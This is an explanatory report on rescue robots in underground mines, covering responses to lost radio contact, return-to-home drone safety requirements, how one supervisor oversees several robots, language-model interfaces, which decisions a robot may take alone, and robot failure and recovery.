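| Response | In gas | In water | Under loose roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Gas may build up around a powered robot | Rising water may submerge it | A rock fall may bury it |
| Retreat until contact returns | Gas may have built up behind it | The way back may have flooded | A fall may have closed the route |
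| Go home | A longer route may cross more gas, with people nearby at the end | More low points to cross | More time under bad roof |
| Land | A damaged battery may ignite gas | The drone may sink | Rubble may tip it over |
| Carry on | Nobody can order it back if gas rises elsewhere | Water may cut it off | A fall may cut it off |

Stopping makes sense if the fault is likely to be brief or moving is dangerous. But if rock is blocking the signal, waiting will not restore it. The robot could first try moving a few centimetres, in case reflected waves are cancelling each other out. *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025) lists four larger moves that Ulam and Arkin proposed in 2004: to the nearest open space, to a stored waypoint, to a nearby slope, or to the last known position of the nearest teammate. None is certain to work underground,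 and a slope may be especially bad for a robot with poor grip.

Retreating along the outward route is often better, because the robot has already crossed that ground and has a record of where it last had contact, but the route can change. In the DARPA final, a moving obstacle blocked one CERBERUS robot, which then got stuck against it while trying to retrace its steps. Only the supervisor could cancel the retreat, and the robot was out of contact, so it stayed stuck for the rest of the run. The same thing happened to a second CERBERUS robot within radio range, and the supervisor got it moving again. One of MARBLE's robots came to a closed trap door, marked the passage as impassable on its map and planned a route around it.

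Returning all the way to the launch point is a poor choice if the robot regains contact on the way. The robot could also run into people if rescuers have moved their fresh air base forward in the meantime. If the base has an air lock, the robot needs a place to wait outside it.

Carrying on without contact is easiest to justify when the task is short and has a clear end. *Underground Multi-robot Systems at Work* (2025) describes a mining robot that was ordered to position its legs just before the Wi-Fi went off. It finished the job, waited, and reported back when the network returned. Exploring damaged ground is much less predictable, but Emesent's *When Minutes Matter Underground* describes at least one success, after a roof collapse covering 22 acres in an Iowa limestone mine. Operators gave a drone waypoints beyond radio range, and it flew more than a kilometre into unstable workings,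 was out of contact for 20 minutes and returned with a scan. Emesent makes the mapping system, so it has an interest in reporting a success. The mission was a survey, and the account doesn't mention missing people or explosive gas. It is still better evidence than a contest that a robot can steer itself through a damaged mine while out of contact.

### The York return-to-home drone

The York project's paper *Safety assurance challenges for autonomous drones in Underground Mining Environments* (Ryan, Badyal and colleagues, 2024) examines the choice to return home in detail. In its example, a pilot remotely flies a drone to inspect newly blasted side tunnels, and the drone must return by itself if it loses contact. This is routine inspection, so it should be easier than rescue.

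The side tunnels branch off a main corridor and are dark, hot and dusty, with uneven floors and continuing rock falls. Reflective survey markers hang from the corridor's roof a few metres apart, but the side tunnels have none. Staff stay in a separate safe zone. If the drone loses contact, landing on the spot is unacceptable because it could be damaged or cause an explosion, and nobody could safely fetch it.

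The researchers identified four hazards that the return function could contribute to:

| Hazard | Example |
|---|---|
| H1: flying too close to a person or moving object | Someone enters the inspection area despite the rules |
| H2: flying under control into a surface or stationary object | The drone misjudges its position and hits a wall |
| H3: losing control | A propeller breaks |
| H4: leaving the zone that is closed to people | The drone flies into an area where staff are working |

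They concentrated on H2. A related York project lists fire or explosion as a separate hazard (Hodge, Lewinska and colleagues, 2024, *ASUMI*), and a rescue team would need to list it separately too.

The first design recorded the pilot's commands and replayed them in reverse, so the drone retraced its whole route, including every side tunnel it had inspected. This wasted time, but the route had been clear on the way in. The design also suited the equipment, since the drone's camera faced only forwards and extra sensors would have shortened its flight.

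### Why replaying the commands fails

A drone that reverses its earlier commands to fly back may drift off its original path. Ryan and colleagues name dust in the propellers, draughts and motion-sensor errors as causes of drift. Rock may also have fallen across the route since the drone passed.

A simple model shows how serious drift can be. Suppose the commands set the drone's speed through the air, and a steady draught pushes it sideways at speed w. On the way in, the pilot notices the drift and steers against it, so the recording includes a sideways speed of −w. On the way back, the software reverses this to +w, which adds to the draught:

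sideways drift on the return = w + w = 2w

With a draught of only 5 centimetres a second, the drone would drift at 10 centimetres a second. From the middle of a passage 9 metres wide, it would reach the wall in 45 seconds. The pilot's corrections, which kept the drone safe on the way in, would make the return more dangerous.

A missing command can be just as dangerous. If the recording leaves out one turn, every later command sends the drone in the wrong direction. The researchers proposed checking and timestamping the recorded commands, and making the drone hover when its status is uncertain.

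Battery life also limits the method. The drone can fly for about 15 minutes at most, and replaying its route at the same speed takes as long as the outward flight. If it loses contact more than seven and a half minutes into the flight, it cannot get home this way. The pilot would have to turn it back before then, or the drone would need a map good enough to skip the side tunnels.

### What the simulation could show

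The researchers derived safety requirements from their analysis, including five for hazard H2. They then tested the design in a simulated mine.

| Requirement | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| DSR1: nobody adds man-made objects to the area during the flight | Met, because the simulation added none |
| DSR2: nobody deliberately moves other objects during the flight | Uncertain, because the simulator might move objects unnaturally |
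| DSR3: the drone uses survey markers and its surroundings to help locate itself | Not observed |
| DSR4: the drone detects objects in its path and changes course | Not observed |
| DSR5: if it finds no way home, the drone moves to the nearest marker and hovers, then lands if contact has not returned by its time limit | Not observed |

DSR3 covers drift, and DSR4 covers new obstacles. DSR5 permits landing as a last resort, preferably in the corridor, where people could retrieve the drone more easily. But if a rock fall has sealed the side tunnel, the drone cannot reach a marker in the corridor, and hovering only drains its battery.

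DSR1 and DSR2 depend on staff following procedures, which is realistic in a working mine. After an explosion, rescuers cannot stop roof supports or machinery from falling across the route, so the robot would have to rely much more on DSR4.

The researchers described the control software as a state machine, a set of states with exact rules for moving between them. They used RoboSim, a notation for robot software that also allows formal proofs and automatic checking. One part of the model reversed the commands, another located the drone and built a map, and a third avoided obstacles. They worked out only the first part in detail, including a step from obstacle avoidance to landing to reflect DSR5.

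Simulation helped find early mistakes. At first the drone did not reverse the commands at all because of a logic error in the model, so the team corrected the model and then the code. The drone also drifted, even though the simulation left out draughts and natural errors in the motion sensors, which strengthened the case for DSR3.

But the simulation did not detect collisions with the tunnel walls, so it could not properly test H2, the hazard that most concerned the researchers. Repeated runs gave different results, which made it hard to check the full range of flight paths. The team also had no quality assurance for the simulation tools. Physical tests could not make up for these limitations because the test space lacked the mine's harsh conditions and the researchers could run only simple tests that would not destroy the drone.

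Ryan and colleagues found no earlier paper that had developed a safety case specifically for autonomous drones in underground mines. Hodge and colleagues state that the ASUMI project developed one for return to home. Their two-page summary lists its parts, including hazard analysis, safety requirements and testing, but does not set out the argument or the evidence. In 2025, Proma, Hodge and Alexander published SCALOFT, the method for testing combinations of conditions. In one test in total darkness, the simulated drone turned a corner and then hit a bar. SCALOFT can supply evidence for a safety case but is not one. As of December 2026, no complete safety case for an autonomous drone in underground mines appears to have been published.

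### When a team loses contact

A rule that is safe for one robot, such as retreating until it regains contact, can cause trouble in a team. Suppose three robots stand 90, 180 and 270 metres into a straight tunnel, and each radio reaches 100 metres. The first robot returns to the base to report a find. The second is now too far from the base, so it retreats 80 metres to regain contact. That leaves the third too far from the second, so it retreats 70 metres. The first robot's return has interrupted the other two searches and shortened the team's reach from 270 metres to 200.

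A fault at the base could be worse, because if its radio failed, all three robots would lose contact at about the same time and might head home together along the same narrow passage. CERBERUS gave its robots individual time limits, which spreads out their returns. PLUTO sent its robots in one by one with shorter and shorter limits, to reduce interference between them and keep the network connected, according to *Mine Tunnel Exploration using Multiple Quadrupedal Robots* (2019). But a time limit only works if the robot can still move, and all of PLUTO's long missions in a research mine ended with a robot falling over.

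Robots also need a rule for when two of them meet in a passage. MARBLE gave each robot a priority, and the one with lower priority waited while the other passed. This prevented collisions and deadlock in the final, but it only helps where there is room to pass.

Robots in a passage too narrow for overtaking can change leaders without having to pass one another. In *Design for One, Deploy for Many*, Argote-Gerald, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025) studied robots following one another through a maze this narrow. When the leader reaches a dead end and finds another robot behind it, it hands the lead to that robot, which guides the group out. The method worked in simulations with up to 300 robots and in experiments with up to 20 small real ones.

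It assumes that the passages form no loops. That may fit a tunnel or a simple cave, but coal mines usually have connected parallel passages. It also assumes that every robot can still move. A broken robot could trap every robot beyond it, and Argote-Gerald and colleagues give no rule for that case.

A relay that one robot drops in a passage may be a new man-made object on another robot's route home, which York's DSR1 forbids. Robots that drop relays therefore need to share the relays' positions or detect them reliably.

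### What to fix before launch

People at the base need to know roughly where a robot that has lost contact might be and when to expect it back, so they should set its time limit, the areas it must not enter and the place where it will wait on its return. A person can change these while the link works, as PLUTO's operators could change the time limit, but the robot should not.

Robots that depend on each other also need some fixed rules. Before launch, the team should decide which robots may leave their relay positions, which robot gives way in a narrow passage, and what the robots do if the base stops transmitting. Otherwise, two robots out of contact could each make a sensible choice and still block each other.

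The robot should have more freedom over its route. Only the robot can detect a new rock fall or rising water while it is out of contact, so it should be able to detour, turn back early or wait, within its limits. It should also choose whether to head for the base or a closer place with a strong signal. But more freedom makes it harder for rescuers to predict where the robot will be and gives testers more situations to cover.

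Safety rules can conflict, so their order of priority matters. A robot may have to cross methane to get home, while its gas rule requires it to switch off. Switching off has to come first unless the robot is approved to keep running in explosive gas. If a robot's retreat is blocked, it should never need a distant person to cancel the retreat. The stuck CERBERUS robot could have tried another route if its software had been allowed to abandon the first one.

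## How one person supervises several robots

A person at the base can influence a robot whenever it is in contact. Under supervised autonomy, this person sets goals, checks what the robots report finding, resolves conflicts between them, and stops any robot that is about to cause harm. DARPA's contest allowed each team only one supervisor, so much of the evidence on how well one person copes comes from it.

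Supervisors set goals for the robots but seldom steer them. Robinson and colleagues explain that CSIRO Data61's supervisor could drive a robot by joystick, but could also mark part of the map as a priority and let the robots divide up the work. The robots then bid for each task, and the one best placed and equipped took it. CERBERUS's supervisor checked finds using a map and compressed images, then approved or discarded each object the robots had detected, according to *CERBERUS*. Conflicts between robots can also be physical, as in one CSIRO run where a walking robot stepped onto another and someone had to stop it.

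Rescue services do not have to follow DARPA's rule. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a military team that divided the work among five roles in five large field experiments. A commander set objectives and changed the plan but never commanded the robots directly. An operator turned the plan into orders. The other roles were a health engineer for the swarm, a field operations officer and field support staff. According to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022), even in the DARPA final up to four other people could set up the robots, but they had no access to the controls or wireless data.

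### How many robots one person can manage

The number of robots one person can operate at once is called the fan-out. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person spends on it. A common version of the formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to put it right:

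fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 180 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help, the fan-out is 180/60 + 1 = 4. While the supervisor helps one robot, the other three keep working, and each needs help just as its turn comes.

Better autonomy raises fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, by lengthening neglect time, the time a robot can work without attention. In an urban search task, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's simulated search levelled off at about eight robots. These numbers depend on the task, so none can be assumed to hold in a mine.

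The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time. In the example, each robot needs attention for 60 seconds in every 240, so four robots take up all of the supervisor's time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Even three robots would exceed that limit, at 75 per cent.

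A bigger problem is that robots do not take turns. If the four robots needed help at random, independent times, two or more would need it at once about 26 per cent of the time, even before any queue built up. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 60 seconds of waiting, the example gives 180/120 + 1 = 2.5 robots. A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In a simulation with four military drones, including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, and most of the waiting came from problems nobody had noticed. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 per cent in a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions. Supervisors with too little work can also miss problems, because bored people stop paying attention.

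Robots underground are especially likely to need help at the same time, because smoke could blind several of them together or a roof fall could close a passage they all need. If four robots stop at once and each needs 60 seconds of the operator's time, the last one waits three minutes. Such delays can occur even when the operator's average workload is low. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots learning to handle objects, estimated that ten robots would occupy one operator for only 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task, but warned that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It suggested pausing a robot until the operator is free. Pausing is harmless in a laboratory, but a robot paused in a mine may be exposed to rising water or gas.

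Lost contact makes the formula even harder to apply. A robot out of range takes up none of the supervisor's time, so the workload looks light until it returns. Suppose three robots come back together, each with ten possible finds, and each find takes 20 seconds to check. The supervisor needs ten minutes to check them all, and a picture of a living person could be the last in the queue.

### CSIRO's 16 missions

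Robinson and colleagues tested what a supervisor adds. In 12 of their 16 missions, run over three days at CSIRO's site in Brisbane, they compared two ways of running the same robots. Each 30-minute mission used two tracked robots and one walking robot, or two walking robots in one pair of missions. The robots searched for 16 objects, including ropes, helmets, drills and a mannequin. The researchers rearranged the course each day with fences, barriers and barrels.

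Two expert operators took part, each with about 100 earlier runs. On each course, an operator first ran a mission with full control of the robots, then watched the robots search the same course by themselves. Robinson and colleagues call the second condition full autonomy, although the operator still had to confirm each find and a safety pilot followed each robot with an emergency stop.

| Measure, over six missions each | Operator could steer | Robots steered themselves |
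|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator checked a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from check to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The operators steered by joystick for only about two minutes per mission. They spent 70 per cent of the time using directed autonomy, in which the robots carry out tasks the operator has chosen or prioritised.

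Most of the operators' advantage came from one pair of missions, in which the team with an operator found 14 objects and the robots alone found seven. One robot got through a narrow gap left by an added obstacle but did not generate a task to continue, so the section beyond went unsearched. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the other five pairs, teams with an operator found 76 objects and the robots alone found 72, according to the mission records. The robots' total across all six pairs is 79 in those records, so the published total of 81 seems to include two finds reported after time ran out. A supervisor may therefore add little on most runs but a great deal on the occasional run where the robots get stuck.

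The safety result is weaker than the reported rates suggest. Robinson and colleagues report one event per 563 minutes of robot time with an operator and one per 371 minutes without. But each condition had only about 570 minutes of robot time, so the rates should be roughly one event per 285 minutes and one per 190 minutes. Either way, the difference is a single event, with two events in the operator condition and three in the other.

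Steering the robots left the operators less time to read what the robots sent. In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin after 43 seconds. The operator did not look at the detection until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and reported it nearly three minutes after that. A 13-minute delay could matter to an injured miner, although the researchers had not asked for fast responses. In the second run of each pair, the operator had already seen the course, which may have made checking easier.

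The operators did not always understand the robots. One expected the robots to run out of time on the paths they chose, but they covered the ground quickly. Another was frustrated when robots kept exploring open areas and ignored an unsearched part of a tunnel. An operator also said that the only way to tell that a robot's motor had failed was to notice that the robot had not moved.

With two operators and six pairs of missions, the experiment can show how a supervisor helps but cannot reliably estimate how much. Conditions were also favourable, because the researchers had placed radio relays in advance and the site had no smoke, explosive gas or real casualties. The other four missions were hour-long searches of natural caves in Queensland, which the researchers analysed afterwards, with no autonomous runs for comparison. There the team found 16 of 44 objects, or 36 per cent. The robots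 and courses differed in too many ways to attribute the lower score to the caves alone, but rescuers should not expect the 94 per cent that the operators achieved in Brisbane.

### Workload, trust and missed alerts

Both operators rated the missions significantly more demanding when they could intervene. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one said. One thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour run on a course that size. These ratings probably understate the workload of a real rescue, because one operator admitted letting the safety pilots worry about damage, and a mine would have no safety pilots beyond the fresh air base.

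Other DARPA teams had similar trouble. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* reports that the MARBLE supervisor's workload rose substantially as the team added robots. According to *NeBula*, CoSTAR's supervisor became a bottleneck even when the robots were near the entrance and in contact. Longer missions may make this worse. In *From One to Many* (2024), people found a task harder when more robots were active, especially in the longest sessions. A rescue can last for days, so supervisors would need to work in shifts and brief whoever takes over.

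Trust affects when a supervisor steps in. After watching the robots work alone, CSIRO's operators said they trusted them more and would intervene less. One recalled a cave run in which operators lost confidence in the software, took control, and rolled the robots over, damaging them. Intervening less would have been better in that run. But the operators gained much of their trust on a familiar course, and it could be misplaced in a mine full of smoke.

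Inexperienced supervisors may misjudge their own ability. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and intervened once in each. Novices intervened earlier than experienced operators, often before the robot had failed. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, against 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for the intermediate group. Yet after a novice intervened, the robot covered no more ground than it did when left alone. Only five participants were experienced and only 19 rated their confidence, so the exact scores deserve little weight, but the results suggest that a supervisor's confidence may not reflect skill. Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help.

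A robot that asks for help too often creates a different problem. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 20 people each supervised one real walking robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking its detections. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert if it had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds. In the third, software trained on earlier missions predicted whether the robot could recover by itself and whether a person's help was likely to work.

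| Alerts | Area explored | Alerts per session | Alerts that led to useful help | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 569 m² | – | – | 51.5 |
| Fixed rules | 596 m² | 17.0 | 47% | 43.8 |
| Learned | 678 m² | 10.7 | 63% | 39.5 |

Participants did better with fewer, better-timed alerts, but their trust in the robot did not change significantly. More than a third of the learned alerts still led to no useful help, either because nobody intervened or because the intervention did not lead to progress. The experiment does not separate these two cases, so it cannot show how many alerts people missed. The experiment also involved only one robot, and Jiang and colleagues leave the case of several robots competing for attention to future work.

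A more important limitation for rescue is that the researchers trained the software to increase the area explored. A robot that drives quickly into methane scores well on that measure, so nothing in its training would lead the software to send an alert. Gas, rising water and a possible survivor therefore need alarms that the learned system cannot suppress, and these should go to the top of the supervisor's queue. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, warn that failing to attend to a high-priority task in time can be catastrophic.

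### Screens, headsets and language models

In the early DARPA events, CERBERUS's supervisor used separate computers for different robots and for the map. For the final, the team moved everything to one computer, as *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* describes. CoSTAR built an assistant called Copilot, which gradually took over some of the supervisor's tasks and suggested what to do next.

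An interface can change how people use a team of robots without making the work feel easier. *HORUS* (2025) compared a mixed-reality headset, which shows virtual objects over the real room, with plain remote control. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale. Headset users reported more mental demand but less frustration. They also tended to send robots to different areas, while people using remote control often concentrated on one robot at a time.

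Telling the supervisor what the robot's surroundings are like can also help. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gave operators summary indicators of the environment in a mock disaster. The operators reported less workload and were quicker to change the robot's level of autonomy when necessary. Such indicators would suit CSIRO's operators, one of whom wanted a warning when a robot was entering dangerous ground.

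Researchers also use large language models to turn ordinary speech into orders for a robot team. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested one with ten operators and three simulated drones, which had to map a disaster area, find survivors and keep a radio link open. The model wrote a plan, the code to carry it out and a plain summary. Any collision, lost link or flight into dangerous wind ended the mission in failure.

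| Who planned the mission | Missions that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Operator wrote the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Language model, no approval | 62% | 387 s |
| Language model, operator approved or corrected the plan | 94% | 463 s |

Approval took about 76 seconds and prevented most of the failures. Workload fell from 71.2 with hand-written code to 28.3 with the full system. This is a drop of 42.9 points, or about 60 per cent, not 42.9 per cent as Ji and colleagues report. Hand-written code is also a weak baseline, since few rescuers would write code during an emergency. A fairer test would compare the model with a map that the supervisor can click on.

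The approval step is the most useful result for underground rescue, but also the hardest to reproduce there. Half of the failures without approval involved winds that appeared after take-off. An operator who receives a weather warning can tell the model to avoid an area, but can't pass the warning to a drone that is out of contact. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) notes that most such systems assume a live link between the robots and the language model. Its method compresses the logic of a task into a very small network that each robot can carry.

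Language models that assist supervisors can fail in other ways. A tired supervisor might say "get that robot over there to handle it", without specifying which robot or where. The interface in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) prompts the supervisor for the missing details before passing on the order. Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams* that, in long missions, a model coordinating robots reasoned less well as the number of robots and targets grew, and stopped monitoring once the team had covered the whole area. Stopping would be dangerous in a mine, where a passage that was safe an hour ago may have filled with gas. Their remedy is to give the model a fresh summary of the map each time, state how old each observation is, and prompt it again when something changes.

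Language models may be easier to justify in a supporting role. *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics* (2026) argues that, for now, they are more useful for diagnosing faults, interpreting data and helping operators than for controlling robots directly. Underwater robots, like underground ones, spend long periods with little contact, so the argument carries over fairly well. For example, a model at the base could sort the backlog of data from a returning robot, while a person still reviewed every possible sighting of a survivor.

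### What oversight means without contact

All these interfaces need a link, which a CERBERUS robot could be without for up to 26 minutes.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, including those for workplace safety and nuclear power. Participants called for evidence that operators can intervene effectively, and for safety mechanisms that allow for the absence of human oversight. An operator cannot intervene when a robot is out of contact, so safety then depends heavily on those mechanisms.

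People can exercise oversight before launch by setting limits that the robot must obey. In the workshop's nuclear case study, a separate safety system monitors an inspection robot and corrects it if it breaks a safety rule. Engineers use mathematical methods to verify that this system behaves as specified. But people have to write the rules before they know what the robot will meet. Engineers can prove that the robot will turn back at a given water depth, but not that the depth is right or that the sensor will read correctly in mud. Very cautious limits can also leave areas unsearched, as MARBLE found with its robots on the DARPA course.

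People could also require the robot to return to radio range and ask before taking certain actions. This keeps a human decision where it matters most, but it is slow. A robot 300 metres beyond radio range, moving at half a metre per second, needs ten minutes to get back in range. The supervisor would be judging pictures at least ten minutes old, and the robot would need another ten minutes to go back and act on the decision. In the meantime, a trapped person might die, or the roof might move and make the approved action unsafe. A supervisor with a queue of requests might also approve them without looking closely. A second robot acting as a relay would shorten the delay, if the team could spare one.

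The remaining option is to wait until the robot returns and then review what it did. In the workshop's underwater case study, two robots inspect the supports of a pier on their own, and people get the data after retrieving them. This works because an inspection can be repeated, but a review cannot undo an explosion or a rock fall. It also depends on recovering the robot's records, and the records investigators most need are those lost with a robot. Robots could reduce this loss by copying their records to each other whenever they meet.

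Only the limits set beforehand constrain a robot while it is out of contact. A rule to ask permission is one of these limits, because the robot must recognise on its own when it has reached a decision it is not allowed to make. Reviewing a mission improves the limits for the next one. Overseeing a distant robot therefore mostly means deciding what it may do, and the supervisor should not be described as controlling it.

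*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) points out that poor awareness of a situation makes it harder to allocate responsibility for mistakes. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor for failing to stop a robot that no signal could reach. The people who set the robot's limits, or sent it out of range without adequate limits, are easier to hold responsible.

### Which decisions a robot may take alone

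A robot's freedom to act should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, whether someone could correct it, and whether people can write a clear rule in advance.

| Decision | May the robot take it alone? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a route or turning back | Yes | It stays within the area and time set before launch |
| Reporting a possible survivor | Yes | It sends the evidence, and a person checks it |
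| Entering gas | Only within limits set before launch | Its approval covers the gas it may meet |
| Moving debris near a person | No | A person watches live and can stop it |
| Reporting an area clear | No | It reports where and how it searched, and a person decides |

A robot that enters explosive gas could ignite it and kill people far away, but a fixed rule can decide whether it enters because the robot can measure methane. A robot approved to keep running in explosive gas may go in. Any other robot should turn back before methane reaches the level at which it must shut down, even if it has detected what may be a person ahead. If its gas sensor fails, it should treat the gas as unsafe.

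It is much harder to write a rule for moving debris. Pulling out one bar may shift the weight of the rubble onto someone underneath, and a camera cannot show what is holding the pile up. A robot with an arm should therefore leave the debris alone, mark the place and get help, or wait there while another robot carries the message. The hardest case is a person who will drown before anyone can answer. Managers could permit the robot to act then, but they would need evidence that it could tell a helpful movement from a fatal one, and none of the trials described here provides any. It is also unsafe to let a robot move debris freely wherever it has detected nobody, because it may have missed a person under the pile.

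If a robot wrongly reports an area clear, the search could end too early. Having a supervisor approve finds does not solve this, because the supervisor can reject false alarms but cannot see what the robot failed to detect. In the CSIRO missions, one helmet was not found within the time limit in any of the four runs on the same course, with or without an operator steering. To judge whether a section is empty, the supervisor needs a map of what the sensors covered, some of the pictures in which the software found nothing, and a warning wherever mud or smoke obscured the camera.

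## Recovering or abandoning a failed robot

A robot that fails underground can sometimes free or restart itself. If it can't, rescuers have to decide whether to wait, send another robot or leave it where it is. A failed robot can also get in their way, so bringing spare robots does not necessarily make a team safer.

### Types of failure and self-recovery

*An Addendum to NeBula* separates faults that start inside a robot, such as a crashed program, from those that start outside it, such as a slippery slope. CoSTAR's robots monitored themselves for both and worked through a fixed list of remedies. If all of them failed, the robot notified the supervisor and waited for instructions. This last step helps only if the robot is in contact with the supervisor.

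| Failure | How the robot or team can detect it | What the robot can try |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | It moves more slowly than its software has ordered | Reset its route planner, wiggle, back out |
| Overturned | A tilt sensor, or a fault signal from the legs | Right itself |
| Flooded | A moisture sensor, or sudden silence | Back out early; very little once water reaches the electronics |
| Sensor blinded | Blank images or few laser returns | Use other sensors, or back out to clearer air |
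| Lost position | Its estimated position jumps or contradicts its map | Reset the map, or return to a place it recognises |
| Software fault | A program stops sending data | Restart the program |
| Flat battery | The charge falls close to what the trip home needs | Turn back early; nothing once the battery is flat |

CoSTAR's software detected stuck robots by comparing the speed it had ordered with the speed it measured, averaged over time so that a brief slip would not set off an alarm. The robot first reset its planner, because sometimes it was not physically stuck and the software had failed to find a route. If that didn't help, the robot wiggled. Detection depends on an accurate speed measurement. A robot that estimates its speed from its wheels will appear to be moving normally when they are spinning in mud.

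A stuck robot can make its situation worse by continuing to try to move. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that, in a preliminary run before the DARPA final, one of the team's walking robots caught a foot in a railway track. It kept trying to walk, and its motors drew so much current that it shut down. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* reports that rails also stopped one of CSIRO Data61's robots after 120 metres because it sat too low. Rails had stopped V2 at Sago more than a decade earlier.

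When one of CoSTAR's walking robots fell, it tried a pre-programmed movement to get back to a sitting position, up to a set number of times. If that worked, it stood up and planned a new route. The Snake Robot that NIOSH funded could also right itself, according to Trevits and colleagues. MARBLE's robots could not right themselves, and the one that fell and lost its position in the DARPA final had no way to recover its position either. A robot that has just got up should therefore check its position before it moves on.

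Some position errors are easy to recognise because they imply something physically impossible. On one CERBERUS robot, drift raised the mapped ground to the level of the robot's knees, so the planner could not find a route. The software detected the error, deleted the local map and built a new one. This got the robot walking again but did not correct its position in the wider course. Another CERBERUS robot came so close to a scaffolding pole that the pole disappeared from its map, and it tried to walk through the pole for about 20 seconds before drifting clear by chance.

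Restarting a program helps if it has crashed, but not if its instructions are wrong. In an earlier DARPA round, a bug kept sending a CERBERUS robot home when it should have been exploring. According to *CERBERUS*, the supervisor gave up on autonomous exploration after 54 minutes and steered the robot by waypoints instead. If the robot had been out of contact, it would probably have kept turning back.

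Running out of battery is the most predictable of these problems. CoSTAR's drone Proxima regularly estimated whether it had enough charge to fly the same distance back, and its engineers set a cautious threshold of 40 per cent to allow for detours. The drone also abandoned its waypoints and flew back if reaching one took much longer than expected from the distance and its speed.

### How often robots fail

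Early failure figures for rescue robots are now mainly of historical interest. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reported a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours for robots in urban search and rescue and military use. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) drew on ten studies of 15 robot models, including the World Trade Center response and two years of regular use of 13 robots.

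If failures occur at a constant average rate, a robot's chance of getting through a mission of t hours without one is

R = e^(−t/M)

where M is the mean time between failures in hours. For a two-hour mission, this gives 72 per cent if M is 6 and 90 per cent if M is 20. But the rate is unlikely to be constant. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the calculation so that the failure rate depends on operating conditions. An hour on a smooth floor should count for less than an hour in rubble.

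The DARPA final provides newer figures for robots under supervised autonomy. Based on the times Biggie and colleagues report, MARBLE's four robots ran for a combined 2.9 hours before they failed or the hour ended. Two failed, the robot that fell and one with a computer hardware fault that better vibration protection might have prevented. That is about one failure every hour and a half, which looks much worse than the early figures. With only two failures, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean time between failures runs from about 24 minutes to 12 hours.

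CERBERUS also had a walking robot stuck behind a moving obstacle when the team's hour ended, so the two teams together lost at least three of eight robots, not counting CERBERUS's rover and drones. The stuck robot operated for only 31 per cent of its time on the course but reported eight of the team's 23 scoring finds, which suggests that a robot that sends its findings back early can be worth sending even if it never returns.

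Thierauf and Scheutz, in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, analysed a much larger record, covering 445 dives by the autonomous research submarine Sentry. They used two language models to sort the dive reports and settled disagreements between the models by hand.

| Outcome | Dives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 56.9% |
| Departed from the plan but completed the mission | 168 | 37.8% |
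| Aborted | 24 | 5.4% |

The dives lasted about 5,400 hours altogether, so Sentry aborted one roughly every 225 hours. A mine robot will probably abort more often, since Sentry travels through open water and its operators can sometimes step in. The record is more useful for showing how often a mission can survive a fault. Of the 192 dives with a problem, seven in eight still met their main goals. The problems came from hardware, software, the environment and people, and no single cause accounted for most of them, so a robot that monitors only its hardware would miss many.

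### A robot for abandoned mines

Carnegie Mellon University built a robot called Groundhog to map abandoned coal mines that people could not enter. Its first serious trial, in October 2002, was in a Pennsylvania mine with too little oxygen for people to stay conscious. The researchers had only partly drained the mine, and Groundhog travelled just over 30 metres before its computer box flooded, according to *3D Mine Mapping* from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. Two days later, with the box sealed, the robot went further and sent live video while more than half submerged.

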